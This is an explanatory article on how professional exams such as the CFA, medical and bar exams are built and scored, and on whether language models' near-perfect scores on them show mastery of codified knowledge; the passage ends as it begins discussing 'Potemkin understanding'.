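# Professional exams, benchmark saturation and whether language models have mastered codified knowledge

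## What professional exams test and why language models are given them

Professional exams are tests that people take to enter an occupation such as medicine, law or investment management, or to gain standing in it. Since 2020, AI researchers have also given these exams, mostly as practice questions, to large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. Scores have risen from little better than guessing to nearly full marks. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (December 2025), Patel, Chen and colleagues tested nine models on mock papers for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, which have three levels and lead to a qualification for investment professionals. They concluded that current models "have now largely mastered the codified knowledge base" of the first two levels.

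What does a near-perfect score show about a model's knowledge, and what can an exam still measure once the best models get almost every question right?

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is knowledge that somebody has written down, in statutes, textbooks, accounting standards or a syllabus. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, and the people who have it often cannot put it fully into words. Contract law involves both. A student can learn from books when an offer binds the person who made it, but a lawyer needs years of negotiating to learn to sense when the other side is about to give way. Michael Kane makes the same distinction in *The Role of Licensure Tests*, an article for the people who run US bar exams. He writes that knowing contract law does not make anyone a good negotiator, but that a lawyer who does not know it puts clients at risk.

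Written exams mainly test codified knowledge, so they are more useful for ruling candidates out than for showing who will be good at the work. A candidate who does badly probably lacks something the work requires, but one who does well may still turn out to be a poor lawyer.

Mastery requires more than a pass. It means answering correctly across the whole syllabus, however the question is worded, and applying the right rule to new facts. A candidate who recognises a rule only in its textbook wording has not mastered it but can still score well. It is also possible to recite a rule without being able to apply it. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gave an example from GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model. It correctly listed the order of arithmetical operations, brackets first, but gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. Models stopped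 making that mistake long ago, but the difference between reciting a rule and applying it matters for any exam that rewards recall.

### How an exam comes together

CFA Institute's *The CFA Program* describes in unusual detail how a professional body makes its exams. The institute starts with a practice analysis, using panels, interviews and surveys to ask investment professionals what the job requires. Their answers shape the syllabus and the weight of each topic. At Level I, ethics makes up 15–20% of the exam, financial statement analysis 11–14% and derivatives 5–8%. The syllabus is divided into learning outcomes, each with a command word such as "calculate" or "describe", and the question writers treat these outcomes as a contract with the candidates.

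More than 100 CFA charterholders, about three quarters of them practitioners, write the questions for the CFA exam. They must write every question so that a candidate can answer it using only the curriculum and its practice problems. This makes the exam very nearly a pure test of codified knowledge.

For multiple-choice items, the writers also supply an answer key and a set of distractors, which are wrong options meant to attract people who lack the knowledge. CFA items have three options, and the writers base the two wrong ones on common mistakes in calculation or logic. A candidate who forgets to annualise a return, for example, may well find the resulting number among the options. New items first appear unscored among the scored ones, which lets the institute see how candidates handle them. If complaints or the pattern of results suggest that a second answer was also right, the staff investigate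 and can give credit for both.

### What the pass mark is for

To set the pass mark, CFA Institute asks a large panel of charterholders to picture a "just-qualified candidate", somebody only just fit to practise. The panellists estimate how that person would do on each exam item. They estimate again after discussing data on the items, and a third time after seeing how the real candidates performed. The basic version, known as the Angoff method, adds up the estimates. If the panel gives the just-qualified candidate an 80% chance on half of 160 items and a 50% chance on the rest, the expected score is 64 + 40 = 104, or 65%. The panel recommends a range, and the institute's governors vote on the final figure.

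This procedure centres on a candidate who would barely pass. The American Board of Radiology (ABR), in *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams*, describes this candidate as someone who practises safely and does well with typical cases but may struggle with rare ones, and who can tell that something is wrong without always knowing why. As Kane and Kane (2018) stress in *Standard Setting 101*, standards are "set rather than 'found'", so there is no true pass mark for the panel to discover. A mark that is too low exposes the public to incompetent practitioners, and one that is too high keeps competent people out and makes their services scarcer.

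A professional exam leads to one decision, pass or fail, so it needs to be most accurate for candidates near the pass mark. After the first round of marking written answers, CFA Institute has a second grader re-mark the papers of roughly the middle 30% of candidates, because the pass mark will fall somewhere among them. Kane is explicit that licensing does not aim to rank candidates by the quality of service they will provide, and he doubts that knowledge far above the pass mark makes for better practice. A pass-fail exam can do without the many items that only the very best candidates get right, which an exam for ranking them would need. If one candidate scores 90% and another 96%, both pass, and the difference may reflect only a handful of awkward questions.

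Researchers grade models by pass rules that differ slightly from CFA Institute's. The institute compares a single scaled score with a single pass mark (at Level I, 1600 on a scale from 1000 to 1900), so strength in equities can make up for weakness in derivatives. Patel and colleagues took their thresholds for the first two levels from an earlier study. At Level I, a model must score 70% overall and at least 60% in every topic, which is a stricter test of breadth than a single total. For Level III, they used an outside estimate of 63%.

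### From a few hundred items to a whole syllabus

No exam can cover a whole syllabus, so examiners test a sample of it. The sample has to be large because candidates do better on some parts than others. Kane recounts that the US National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to assess medical students at the bedside of real patients. When two observers rated the same student in different situations, they agreed no more often than chance would predict. With only a few realistic tasks, a score depends too much on which tasks and graders the candidate happens to get. Using many short items reduces the effect of that luck.

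Suppose a candidate could answer 70% of all the questions an exam might fairly include. On n items drawn at random, the candidate's score will typically differ from 70% by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is 3.0 percentage points for 240 items and 3.4 for 180. As this small difference would suggest, when CFA Institute cut Level I from 240 items to 180 in 2021, an independent study found no loss of reliability and equally consistent pass decisions. Drawing items in proportion to the topic weights reduces the error further, because it prevents a single topic, such as bonds, from dominating an exam by chance.

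This reasoning works for any test-taker, human or machine, if the items are a fair sample and the test-taker has not seen them before. But it only supports a conclusion about how the test-taker would do on more items of the same kind. Concluding that the test-taker has mastered the subject requires further assumptions, which are easy to overlook because they hold so widely among human candidates.

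Hardly anyone can memorize thousands of old questions word for word, so the easiest way for a person to prepare for an unseen exam is to learn the rules behind the questions. Candidates also have to study the entire curriculum because they can't tell which parts will come up, and a good result on the sampled parts suggests similar work on the rest. Human knowledge also tends to carry over to similar problems, so someone who can price a bond with yearly coupons can usually price one with half-yearly coupons. The wrong answer options are based on mistakes people make, so a person who avoids those options has probably avoided the mistakes. A system that learned in some other way might make mistakes that the question writers didn't anticipate.

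A human candidate's score is also usually backed by training or work experience. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) gives the example of medical board exams, which people take at the end of medical school, so a pass usually implies years of training. The CFA charter likewise requires work experience in addition to the exams. A model that passes has no such background, so any conclusion drawn from its pass has to rest on the score alone.

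In testing, reliability is the share of the variation in candidates' scores that reflects real differences among them rather than chance. It therefore depends on the population taking the exam as well as on the exam itself. *Position* (2025), a paper urging researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests, argues that a language model does not come from the population on which the makers calibrated the test. A model's score therefore need not mean what the same score means for a person. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that competition keeps changing the population of models, which makes it hard to find patterns in the scores that will hold for the next generation. These are good reasons to check the tests' assumptions again for models, but they don't establish how many of those assumptions fail.

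### The CFA, medical and bar exams

The CFA exams have three levels, each taken in two sessions of two and a quarter hours. An item set is a case description followed by four multiple-choice questions. Candidates answer constructed-response questions in their own words, and graders mark the answers against a rubric. CFA Institute gives the current formats as follows.

| Level | Main emphasis | Format | Scored part |
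|---|---|---|---|
| I | Knowledge and comprehension | 180 separate multiple-choice items | 160 items |
| II | Application and analysis | 22 item sets (88 items) | 20 sets |
| III | Synthesis and evaluation | 11 item sets and 11 constructed-response cases | 10 sets and 10 cases, each case worth up to 12 points |

Level III is the only level at which candidates have to write their own answers instead of choosing from options. Its questions are still narrow, and one may require only three reasons. Using many small questions lets the institute test more of the syllabus than a few long essays would.

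Doctors in the United States take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to qualify for a licence. Its practice questions typically describe a patient. In one that Hendrycks and colleagues reproduce, a surgeon removes a man's thyroid gland and ties off several vessels on the left side of the neck to stop the bleeding. Afterwards the man's blood calcium is low, and the candidate must identify the damaged vessel that explains the laboratory results. The anatomy is in any textbook, but the question does not name the structure that matters, so the candidate has to infer the steps from the blood test to the artery.

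US states run the bar exam for future lawyers, and many use a shared version, the Uniform Bar Exam. Kane describes the exam's typical task as applying legal principles to a set of facts. In a multiple-choice question, candidates might read about a client's situation and choose which of several courses of action to recommend. Such judgements may have no single correct answer, so the question writers try to make one option clearly the best. For essays, the examiners write a model answer and a scoring guide, and the graders practise on sample papers until their marks agree.

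The medical and bar exams lead to a licence, a government's permission to practise. The CFA charter is a voluntary certification, although CFA Institute calls it a de facto condition of employment at many investment firms. Raymond, in *Job Analysis, Practice Analysis, and the Content of Credentialing Examinations*, says that the line between licensing and certification is often blurred, and that both kinds of exam are meant to verify that candidates have "mastered" what their profession requires. Mastery in this sense means reaching the pass mark, which is a far lower standard than answering correctly across the whole syllabus.

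### MMLU and the turn to exams for machines

The 2020 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues turned questions of this kind into a standard test for language models. Models had been catching up with people on one language test after another, sometimes within a year of its release, and many of those tests covered abilities that almost every child has. The paper instead tested subjects that people must study to learn. Its collection, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), holds 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered them by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the USMLE. The questions are multiple choice, with four options each, because a program can mark such answers instantly, whereas there was no agreed way to measure the quality of written answers.

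Guessing yields 25% on MMLU. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%. They used the scores of human test-takers at the 95th percentile of the original exams (around 87% for the USMLE) and made educated guesses where no such scores existed. The estimate therefore doesn't describe any actual person or group, and nobody is an expert in all 57 subjects.

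MMLU reuses the exams' questions but leaves out most of the rest of their design. It has no practice analysis, no topic weights based on the needs of a job and no pass mark. It produces a percentage score that people use to rank models, but licensing bodies don't design their questions for that purpose.

From 2023, exam scores became headline measures of progress in AI, partly because most people know what it means for a person to pass the bar or qualify as a doctor. By mid-2024, the leading models scored about 88% on MMLU, close to the estimated score for experts. On mock CFA papers, models went from failing the first two levels to near-perfect scores on Level I in less than three years.

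## The case that models have mastered codified professional knowledge

The view that language models have mastered codified professional knowledge rests mainly on the CFA exams, where models have gone from clear failure to near-perfect scores. This view leaves open whether a model could do the job. At one point, Patel and colleagues go further and write that reasoning models surpass the expertise required of junior and mid-level financial analysts. The case is stronger without that claim, because an exam in written knowledge cannot establish it.

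### The CFA study of December 2025

Patel and colleagues assembled 980 questions from eight mock CFA exams. Three Level I exams supplied 540 multiple-choice questions and two Level II exams supplied another 176, all from CFA Institute's practice packs for 2024 and 2025. The Level III questions, 132 multiple-choice and 132 constructed-response, came from the 2025 mocks of AnalystPrep, an exam preparation company. The researchers wanted recent questions because CFA Institute had revised the curriculum in both years, and because older questions have had more time to enter models' training data.

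Six of the nine models were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The other three, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were older. Each model answered under two conditions. One was a zero-shot prompt to answer directly, giving only a letter for multiple-choice items. The other was a chain-of-thought prompt to reason step by step first. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, marked the written answers for Level III using a reference answer and AnalystPrep's rubric.

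The pass rules for the first two levels come from *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?* (2023), by Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues. CFA Institute does not publish the percentage of correct answers needed to pass, so they estimated it, partly from scores candidates reported on Reddit. A model passes Level I with 70% overall and at least 60% in every topic, and Level II with 60% overall and at least 50% in every topic. Level III has no minimum by topic, and the 63% threshold applies to the average of the multiple-choice and written scores. Unlike CFA Institute, some licensing bodies set minimums by subject. In the short-answer part of the 2026 Japanese bar exam, candidates needed 99 of 175 points and at least 40% in every subject, according to *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026).

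The table gives each model's better score from the two prompts, in per cent.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.6 | 93.2 | 81.8 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 94.3 | 75.0 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 92.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| Grok 4 | 95.9 | 86.4 | 78.0 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
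| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 73.9 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4 | 80.9 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 58.1 |
| ChatGPT | 64.4 | 48.3 | 54.5 | 44.4 |

All six reasoning models passed all three levels. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on Level I, missing 13 of 540 questions (the paper's abstract mistakenly assigns this score to Level II), and GPT-5 scored 94.3% on Level II, missing about ten of 176. The best Level III scores were lower, at 86.4% on the multiple-choice questions (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 92.0% on the written ones (Gemini 3.0 Pro). GPT-4o also passed all three levels, while GPT-4 failed Level III by one percentage point.

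Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4's score by 7.6 points on Level I and 14.2 on Level II, but changed the reasoning models' scores on those levels by less than two points in either direction. This small change is only weak evidence that the reasoning models recall answers without working them out, because they work through the problem whatever the prompt.

### How failure turned into near-perfect scores

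Callanan and colleagues (2023) tested only ChatGPT and GPT-4, on five Level I and two Level II mock CFA exams. Without worked examples or a request for reasoning in the prompt, ChatGPT scored 58.8% on Level I and 46.6% on Level II, and GPT-4 scored 73.2% and 57.4%. They concluded that ChatGPT would probably fail both levels and that GPT-4 had a decent chance of passing if the prompt included worked examples or asked for reasoning.

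They also looked at Level I questions that a model got right when it answered directly but wrong when it reasoned step by step. Missing knowledge, such as a misunderstood concept or a wrong formula, caused half of these errors for GPT-4 and 55% for ChatGPT. These were only some of each model's errors, but they show that the models of 2023 still had gaps in the textbook material.

A year later, *The State of the Art of Large Language Models* (Mahfouz, Callanan and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models. GPT-4o reached 88.1% on Level I and 76.7% on Level II. No model passed Level III. GPT-4o came closest, with 55.0% overall and 46.2% on the essays.

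One of their experiments helps separate knowing the material from using it. They gave Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, passages from CFA textbooks along with the questions. Its score rose from 68.3% to as much as 80.0% on Level I, but only from 58.0% to at most 62.5% on Level II. The textbook made up for much of what the model lacked at Level I. At Level II, the model also had to work out which rule applied to the case, and the textbook helped little with that. The models that scored above 90% on Level II in 2025 had therefore probably learned more than the contents of the textbooks.

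Level III followed in July 2025. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models. o4-mini scored highest, with 79.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.9%. The leading models had similar scores on the multiple-choice questions and differed more on the essays.

These studies used different mock papers, so easier questions could account for part of the rise. Patel and colleagues also gave the old models the new papers, which allows a check. Answering directly, GPT-4 scored 73.3% on Level I, against 73.2% in 2023, and ChatGPT scored 58.9%, against 58.8%. On Level II both did slightly worse than before. With step-by-step prompting, however, GPT-4 scored seven points higher than in 2023 on Level I and more than eight points higher on Level II. Even if easier papers explain all of that gain, they account for less than a third of the rise from GPT-4's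 best 2023 scores to the best 2025 scores.

The Level III scores are harder to compare across studies because the mocks, prompts and marking changed. GPT-4o scored 46.2% on the essays in 2024, 61.1% in July 2025 and 66.7% in December 2025, though an updated version of the model may explain some of the rise. Comparing models within the December study is fairer, and there Gemini 3.0 Pro beat GPT-4o by 25 points on the same essays with the same marker.

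### Scores on other professional exams in 2026

If models had mastered only the CFA curriculum, the result would be a curiosity. Similar scores have since come from several other professions.

Medicine has the most evidence. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) used 1,273 items from MedQA, a public collection of US medical exam questions. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.9% correctly at low reasoning effort. In *From Small to Large* (2026), all 14 models cleared the 60% pass mark for MedQA. The best of them, Qwen 3.7 Plus, scored 94.7%, compared with 87.0% for human experts and 86.1% for GPT-4 in 2023.

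Two Japanese studies tested models on official licensing exams. In *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026) compared three open-weight models, which anyone can download, to choose one to run inside a university hospital. All three scored at least 475 out of 500 on the February 2026 medical licensing exam. *JMed48k* (2026) covers five years of exams in eleven health professions, including dentistry, pharmacy and nursing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 reached the official pass mark in all 55 exams, although both scored only about 82% in dentistry.

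*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a model built by the publisher Thomson Reuters, compared several leading models on 608 multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 94.7%. Results are less impressive on Taiwan's bar exam, which includes written answers and requires candidates to finish in the top third to pass. In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), five models met the threshold for admission, but the better ones only approached the average score of the people admitted.

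Outside the traditional professions, *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) covers 60 models and 30 exams from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB). GPT-5 passed all but one exam.

| Exam | Model | Study | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical exam questions (MedQA) | GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | Freyer and colleagues, October 2026 | 96.9% |
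| Japanese medical licensing exam, February 2026 | GLM-5.1, without images | Enda and colleagues, October 2026 | 481 of 500 points |
| US bar exam, multiple-choice questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chen and colleagues, August 2026 | 95.9% |
| Taiwanese bar exam | GPT-5.2 | *TW-LegalBench*, June 2026 | Met the admission threshold |
| Japanese exams for 11 health professions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | *JMed48k*, May 2026 | 92.8%; passed 55 of 55 |
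| ISTQB software-testing exams | GPT-5 | *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, March 2026 | Passed 29 of 30 |

Accountancy is a gap in this evidence. Chen and colleagues include a set of tax questions, on which Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest with 88.7%, but the set is a benchmark for models, not a licensing exam.

### From high scores to mastery

The argument for mastery starts from the fact that a professional syllabus is public and finite. The CFA curriculum is a known set of readings and learning outcomes, so the claim that a model has mastered the codified knowledge of Level I is about specific material, whereas nobody could check whether a model has mastered "finance".

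The 540 Level I items are a large sample of the questions that such an exam could ask. If they were drawn at random, the standard error of Gemini 3.0 Pro's score would be about 0.7 percentage points, so its score on all questions of the same kind would very probably lie between 96% and 99%.

Guessing cannot account for much of this either. Suppose a model knows a share k of the material and guesses blindly at the rest. With three options per question, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/3. A model that knew two thirds of the material would score about 78%. To reach 97.6%, it would have to know about 96%. That estimate would be lower if the model could eliminate wrong options without knowing the subject.

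Every reasoning model also met the minimum in every topic at both levels, so none reached a high total while being ignorant of a whole topic. This evidence is fairly weak at Level II, where some topics had only 12 questions across the two papers and six right answers were enough.

Earning such scores takes more than recall. The prompt for a Level II question, including the case description, averages about 1,100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The candidate has to find the relevant facts in it and decide which rule applies. About 41% of the Level II questions also require a calculation. Applying the right rule to new facts is part of mastery, and the models did it on more than 85% of the questions. They also passed the written questions at Level III, which give no options to choose from.

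Some of the remaining errors may also be due more to the answer key than to the model. One Level I item concerns a theorem by the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller. Their Proposition I holds that, without taxes, a company cannot change its total value by borrowing more. GPT-5 chose the statement that any increase in the cost of equity must exactly offset the greater use of cheaper debt. The keyed answer is that shareholders demand a higher return as debt grows. In its reasoning, GPT-5 assigned that statement to Proposition II, where finance textbooks usually put it. An expert might have given the same answer as GPT-5. Other errors are real misapplications of a rule, most often in ethics.

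Finally, the result repeats across professions with different syllabuses, examiners and languages, so the high CFA scores are unlikely to come from a peculiarity of the CFA curriculum. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, call strong results on licensing exams "meaningful evidence of domain expertise rather than superficial pattern matching" because professional bodies run these exams and grade them against fixed pass marks. That makes an exam a good test of people, but it does not prevent a model from exploiting a common format, and most of the exams in the table are multiple-choice. The repetition therefore does much less to rule out a general skill at multiple-choice tests.

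Hwang and colleagues also found an exam that a capable model failed. They gave Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model that runs on a single workstation, 697 questions from the US exam in engineering fundamentals for nuclear reactor operators. It answered 51.9% correctly and passed none of the 14 exam papers, where the pass mark is 80%. It passed eight after the researchers trained it on about 3,600 other exam questions with worked explanations and let it consult official handbooks.

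Model size doesn't fully explain the result, since Qwen 3.5 35B, which is only slightly larger, cleared the medical pass mark in *From Small to Large*. Hwang and colleagues point out that the web has far more text about medicine and law than about reactor operation. The largest current models might well pass the reactor exam. Still, the result suggests that a model may not reliably learn codified knowledge if little has been published about it, and that success in medicine, law and finance is a poor guide to how models will do in more obscure occupations.

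### Mock papers, an AI marker and possible leakage

Patel and colleagues acknowledge three limits. The first is that their Level III papers come from AnalystPrep, whose cases may be simpler, and wrong answer options less subtle, than those in the real exam. This doesn't affect their main conclusion, which concerns Levels I and II, where they used official material. But CFA Institute does not release its past exams, so even official practice papers are a substitute. Official mocks also exist for Level III. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) uses five of them, but only their multiple-choice questions, and the mocks predate the 2025 curriculum revision.

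They also warn that an AI marker such as o4-mini may favour long answers and overlook small errors of logic. Gemini 3.0 Pro's written score rose from 86.6% to 92.0% with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and the extra length may have helped. There is some evidence that AI markers can also be too harsh. Shetty and colleagues had a certified human grader and GPT-4.1 mark the same 989 essay answers. The human gave 5.6 points more on average, and the two gave identical marks about 70% of the time. GPT-4.1 had instructions to be strict, so this finding may not apply to o4-mini. But only a very large marking error would change the outcome, because Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 80.3% on the multiple-choice questions under the same prompt and needed only 46% on the written part to pass, half of what o4-mini awarded.

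Leakage is the most serious of the three because it could also affect Levels I and II. The mock papers are behind a paywall, but Patel and colleagues cannot rule out that the models' training data included paraphrased versions of the questions or discussions of them. The same doubt applies to the highest percentage in the table above. Freyer and colleagues note that the MedQA questions are public and that their study did not measure whether the models had seen them.

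The Japanese medical exam is better evidence on this point. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, two months before the exam, so the model cannot have trained on its questions. Enda and colleagues report that it scored 475 out of 500 (95%) without seeing any of the images. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, released two months after the exam, scored only five or six points more. Training on similar exams from earlier years might still have helped.

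## The case that exam scores do not show mastery in a machine

Critics of the mastery claim argue that even a perfect score on an exam with no leaked questions could mean less for a model than for a person, because inferring ability from a score relies on facts about people. Examiners know roughly how people learn and which mistakes they make, but they know much less about how models go wrong.

### What a score assumes about the test-taker

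Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. A construct is an ability or trait, such as legal knowledge, that nobody can measure directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the ability behind it. The same score can therefore support a modest claim but not a bolder one. For example, they judge GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to be generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths, but they want more clarity where people read its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". Similarly, a CFA score could be good evidence that a model can answer Level I questions but poor evidence that it knows finance.

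Michael Kane, whose account of licensing exams stresses what they leave out, divides the reasoning from exam answers to a licensing decision into four steps. An examiner uses the marked answers to assign a score, the score to estimate how the test-taker would do on other questions and other days, that estimate to judge competence outside the exam, and that judgement to make a decision such as granting a licence. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to models. The claim that a model has mastered codified knowledge does not extend to competence at work, but it needs a demanding version of the second step, because mastery covers every wording of a question and new sets of facts.

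Makers of AI benchmarks often skip this reasoning. Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review also found that 38.2% of the benchmarks reused material from human exams or other existing sources, and such reuse can bring in assumptions that suit only people. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would not predict its performance with larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues say models struggle with.

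The review shows that evidence of validity is often missing, not that the benchmarks are invalid. Its coding also involved judgement, and when reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

*Position*, the paper that urges researchers to stop giving human tests to AI, compares the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would take a zero to mean that the robot had died. The paper's formal requirement is measurement invariance. If X stands for the answers, ξ for the ability and g for the group a test-taker belongs to, then

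F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where F is the probability distribution of the answers. Put simply, two test-takers of equal ability must have the same chances on every question, whichever group they come from. A simple model of the answer to question i is Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ, in which αᵢ reflects how easy the question is, λᵢ how strongly the answer depends on the ability, and εᵢ chance. A question about an obscure statute might have a high λ among lawyers, since only the well-read get it right, and a λ near zero among models that have all read the statute.

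*Position* argues that without a check on these values, nobody can assume that a score measures the same trait in a model as it does in people. The paper applies this argument mainly to traits such as intelligence and personality, and it accepts that benchmarks can still rank models. Mastery of a syllabus is simpler, because a model that answered every possible question correctly would have mastered the syllabus whether or not its ability resembled a human one. Invariance still matters because examiners ask only a sample of the questions, and their confidence in the sample comes from experience with people.

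Riemer and Peter (2026) go further in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. They accept that a good bar exam result predicts a competent lawyer, because the understanding a person needs to pass carries over to the job. For AI, they write, the exam "measures only performance on the test itself". AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* argued in 2023 that human benchmarks are meaningless for bots. Taken literally, that claim means a model's score cannot even predict that it will do well on next year's paper, which the Japanese medical results contradict. A more careful version of the argument needs evidence that models and people differ in a way that matters for the exam.

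### The Spanish specialty exams of January 2026

García-Hidalgo and colleagues looked for such a difference question by question. Graduates in Spain compete for specialist training places through parallel national exams in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Each question has four options, and a right answer earns three points while a wrong one loses one. Because these exams are meant to rank candidates rather than license them, many questions are hard even for well-prepared people.

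The researchers gave 839 valid questions from the January 2026 exams to 12 configurations. These were GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), each tested with a neutral prompt and with one that asked for an expert's answer. Each configuration took the exams once. The best, GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt, answered 795 questions correctly (94.8%). Of the 828 questions with complete data for both people and models, all 12 configurations got 668 right (80.7%).

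| Exam | GPT-5.2, high effort | Average share of candidates correct | Correlation of human and machine difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.5% | 67.7% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 90.5% | 61.7% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 92.4% | 55.2% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 97.1% | 65.6% | 0.38 |

The candidates' figures leave out people who skipped a question. The nursing and pharmacy scores probably understate the models' ability a little, because the researchers gave the models the image questions in those exams without the images.

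### A correlation of 0.40

For each question, García-Hidalgo and colleagues calculated the share of candidates and the share of the 12 configurations that got it right, then ranked the questions by each share and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.45. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order of difficulty was the same for people and models, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

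The ceiling alone would lower this figure, because four fifths of the questions are tied at a perfect machine score, leaving few differences in rank to compare. The researchers therefore simulated what the correlation would be if people and models differed only in strength. They assumed that each question had a single difficulty for everyone and that the models had the same head start on every question. The head start multiplies the odds of a right answer, so a head start of 20 turns a 50% chance into 95% and a 25% chance into 87%. They set its size so that the simulated models matched the real models' average score.

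Across 2,000 simulations, the expected correlation was 0.63, and none produced a correlation as low as 0.40. The simulations also predicted about 51 questions that all 12 configurations but fewer than half the candidates would get right, and the actual number was 147.

The models' advantage over human candidates varied between questions by more than it would if they were simply stronger candidates with the same strengths and weaknesses. This does not show that the exams measure a different ability in models, as García-Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge, or that the models lack knowledge. Surgeons and pharmacists would also find different questions hard, and the study has no figure for two such groups to compare with 0.40.

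The excess also favours the models, because it is among questions that people got wrong and models got right. One plausible reason is that many of these questions depend on rarely used facts, which people forget and models retain. There were no questions that at least 80% of candidates got right and most configurations got wrong. The simulation predicts this too, so it is not evidence that people and models think alike, but it leaves the sceptic without an example of a model failing an easy question.

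Twelve configurations of four models, from two companies, give only a coarse estimate of how hard a question is for machines. With other selections from the panel, the rank correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.40. The researchers corrected only the ordinary (Pearson) correlation for assumed measurement error, and it rose from 0.42 to just 0.45. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* compares people and chatbots using a formal psychometric method for finding questions that work differently for two groups. García-Hidalgo and colleagues could not use this method because they had only the candidates' combined results, not individual answer sheets.

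*Evidence-Grounded Subspecialty Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 120 questions from a 2025 self-assessment for endocrinologists. The model scored 94.7% on the questions that people found easy, 80.3% on the middle group and 53.3% on those that fewer than half the human respondents got right. Questions that were harder for people were therefore also harder for the model, at least across these three broad groups. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) found that how well models reproduce the human order of difficulty varies widely between subjects and tests, so the Spanish figure does not hold for every exam.

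Newer models may make the comparison impossible on Spanish questions of this kind. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol made one error on 172 rheumatology questions from Spanish specialty exams, which is too few errors to rank the questions by difficulty.

### Results from Spain that do not help the sceptic

In the Spanish data, surface clues in badly written options are much too weak to explain model scores above 90%. García-Hidalgo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to pick the right answer from features such as an option's length, its position and words like "always". It scored 34.4%, against 25% for guessing, and always picking the longest option scored 34.6%. The models did only slightly better on the questions the classifier got right than on the rest, and the difference was uncertain once the researchers allowed for how hard the questions were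 for people. The classifier could not detect subtler clues or earlier exposure to similar questions.

The models' mistakes also looked fairly human. Across 672 wrong answers, the models chose the wrong option most popular with human candidates 63.7% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong options in the same proportions as people, the figure would have been 64.9%, a difference within the margin of error. This result does not support the argument that models make mistakes unlike people's. It does not prove that they share people's misconceptions either, since both may choose whichever wrong option looks most plausible.

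Some of the remaining errors may reflect disputed answers in the official key rather than gaps in knowledge. Faculty members agreed with the key on only 88.1% of the psychology questions, below GPT-5.2's score of 92.4%. Both figures measure agreement with the disputed key, so they do not show that GPT-5.2 knows more psychology than the faculty.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that a model's high score is not equivalent to a human's as evidence of professional competence. A supporter of the mastery claim could accept this caution about interpreting scores, since codified knowledge is only part of competence.

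### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) challenge exam scores more directly in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start by observing that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to expose the mistake.

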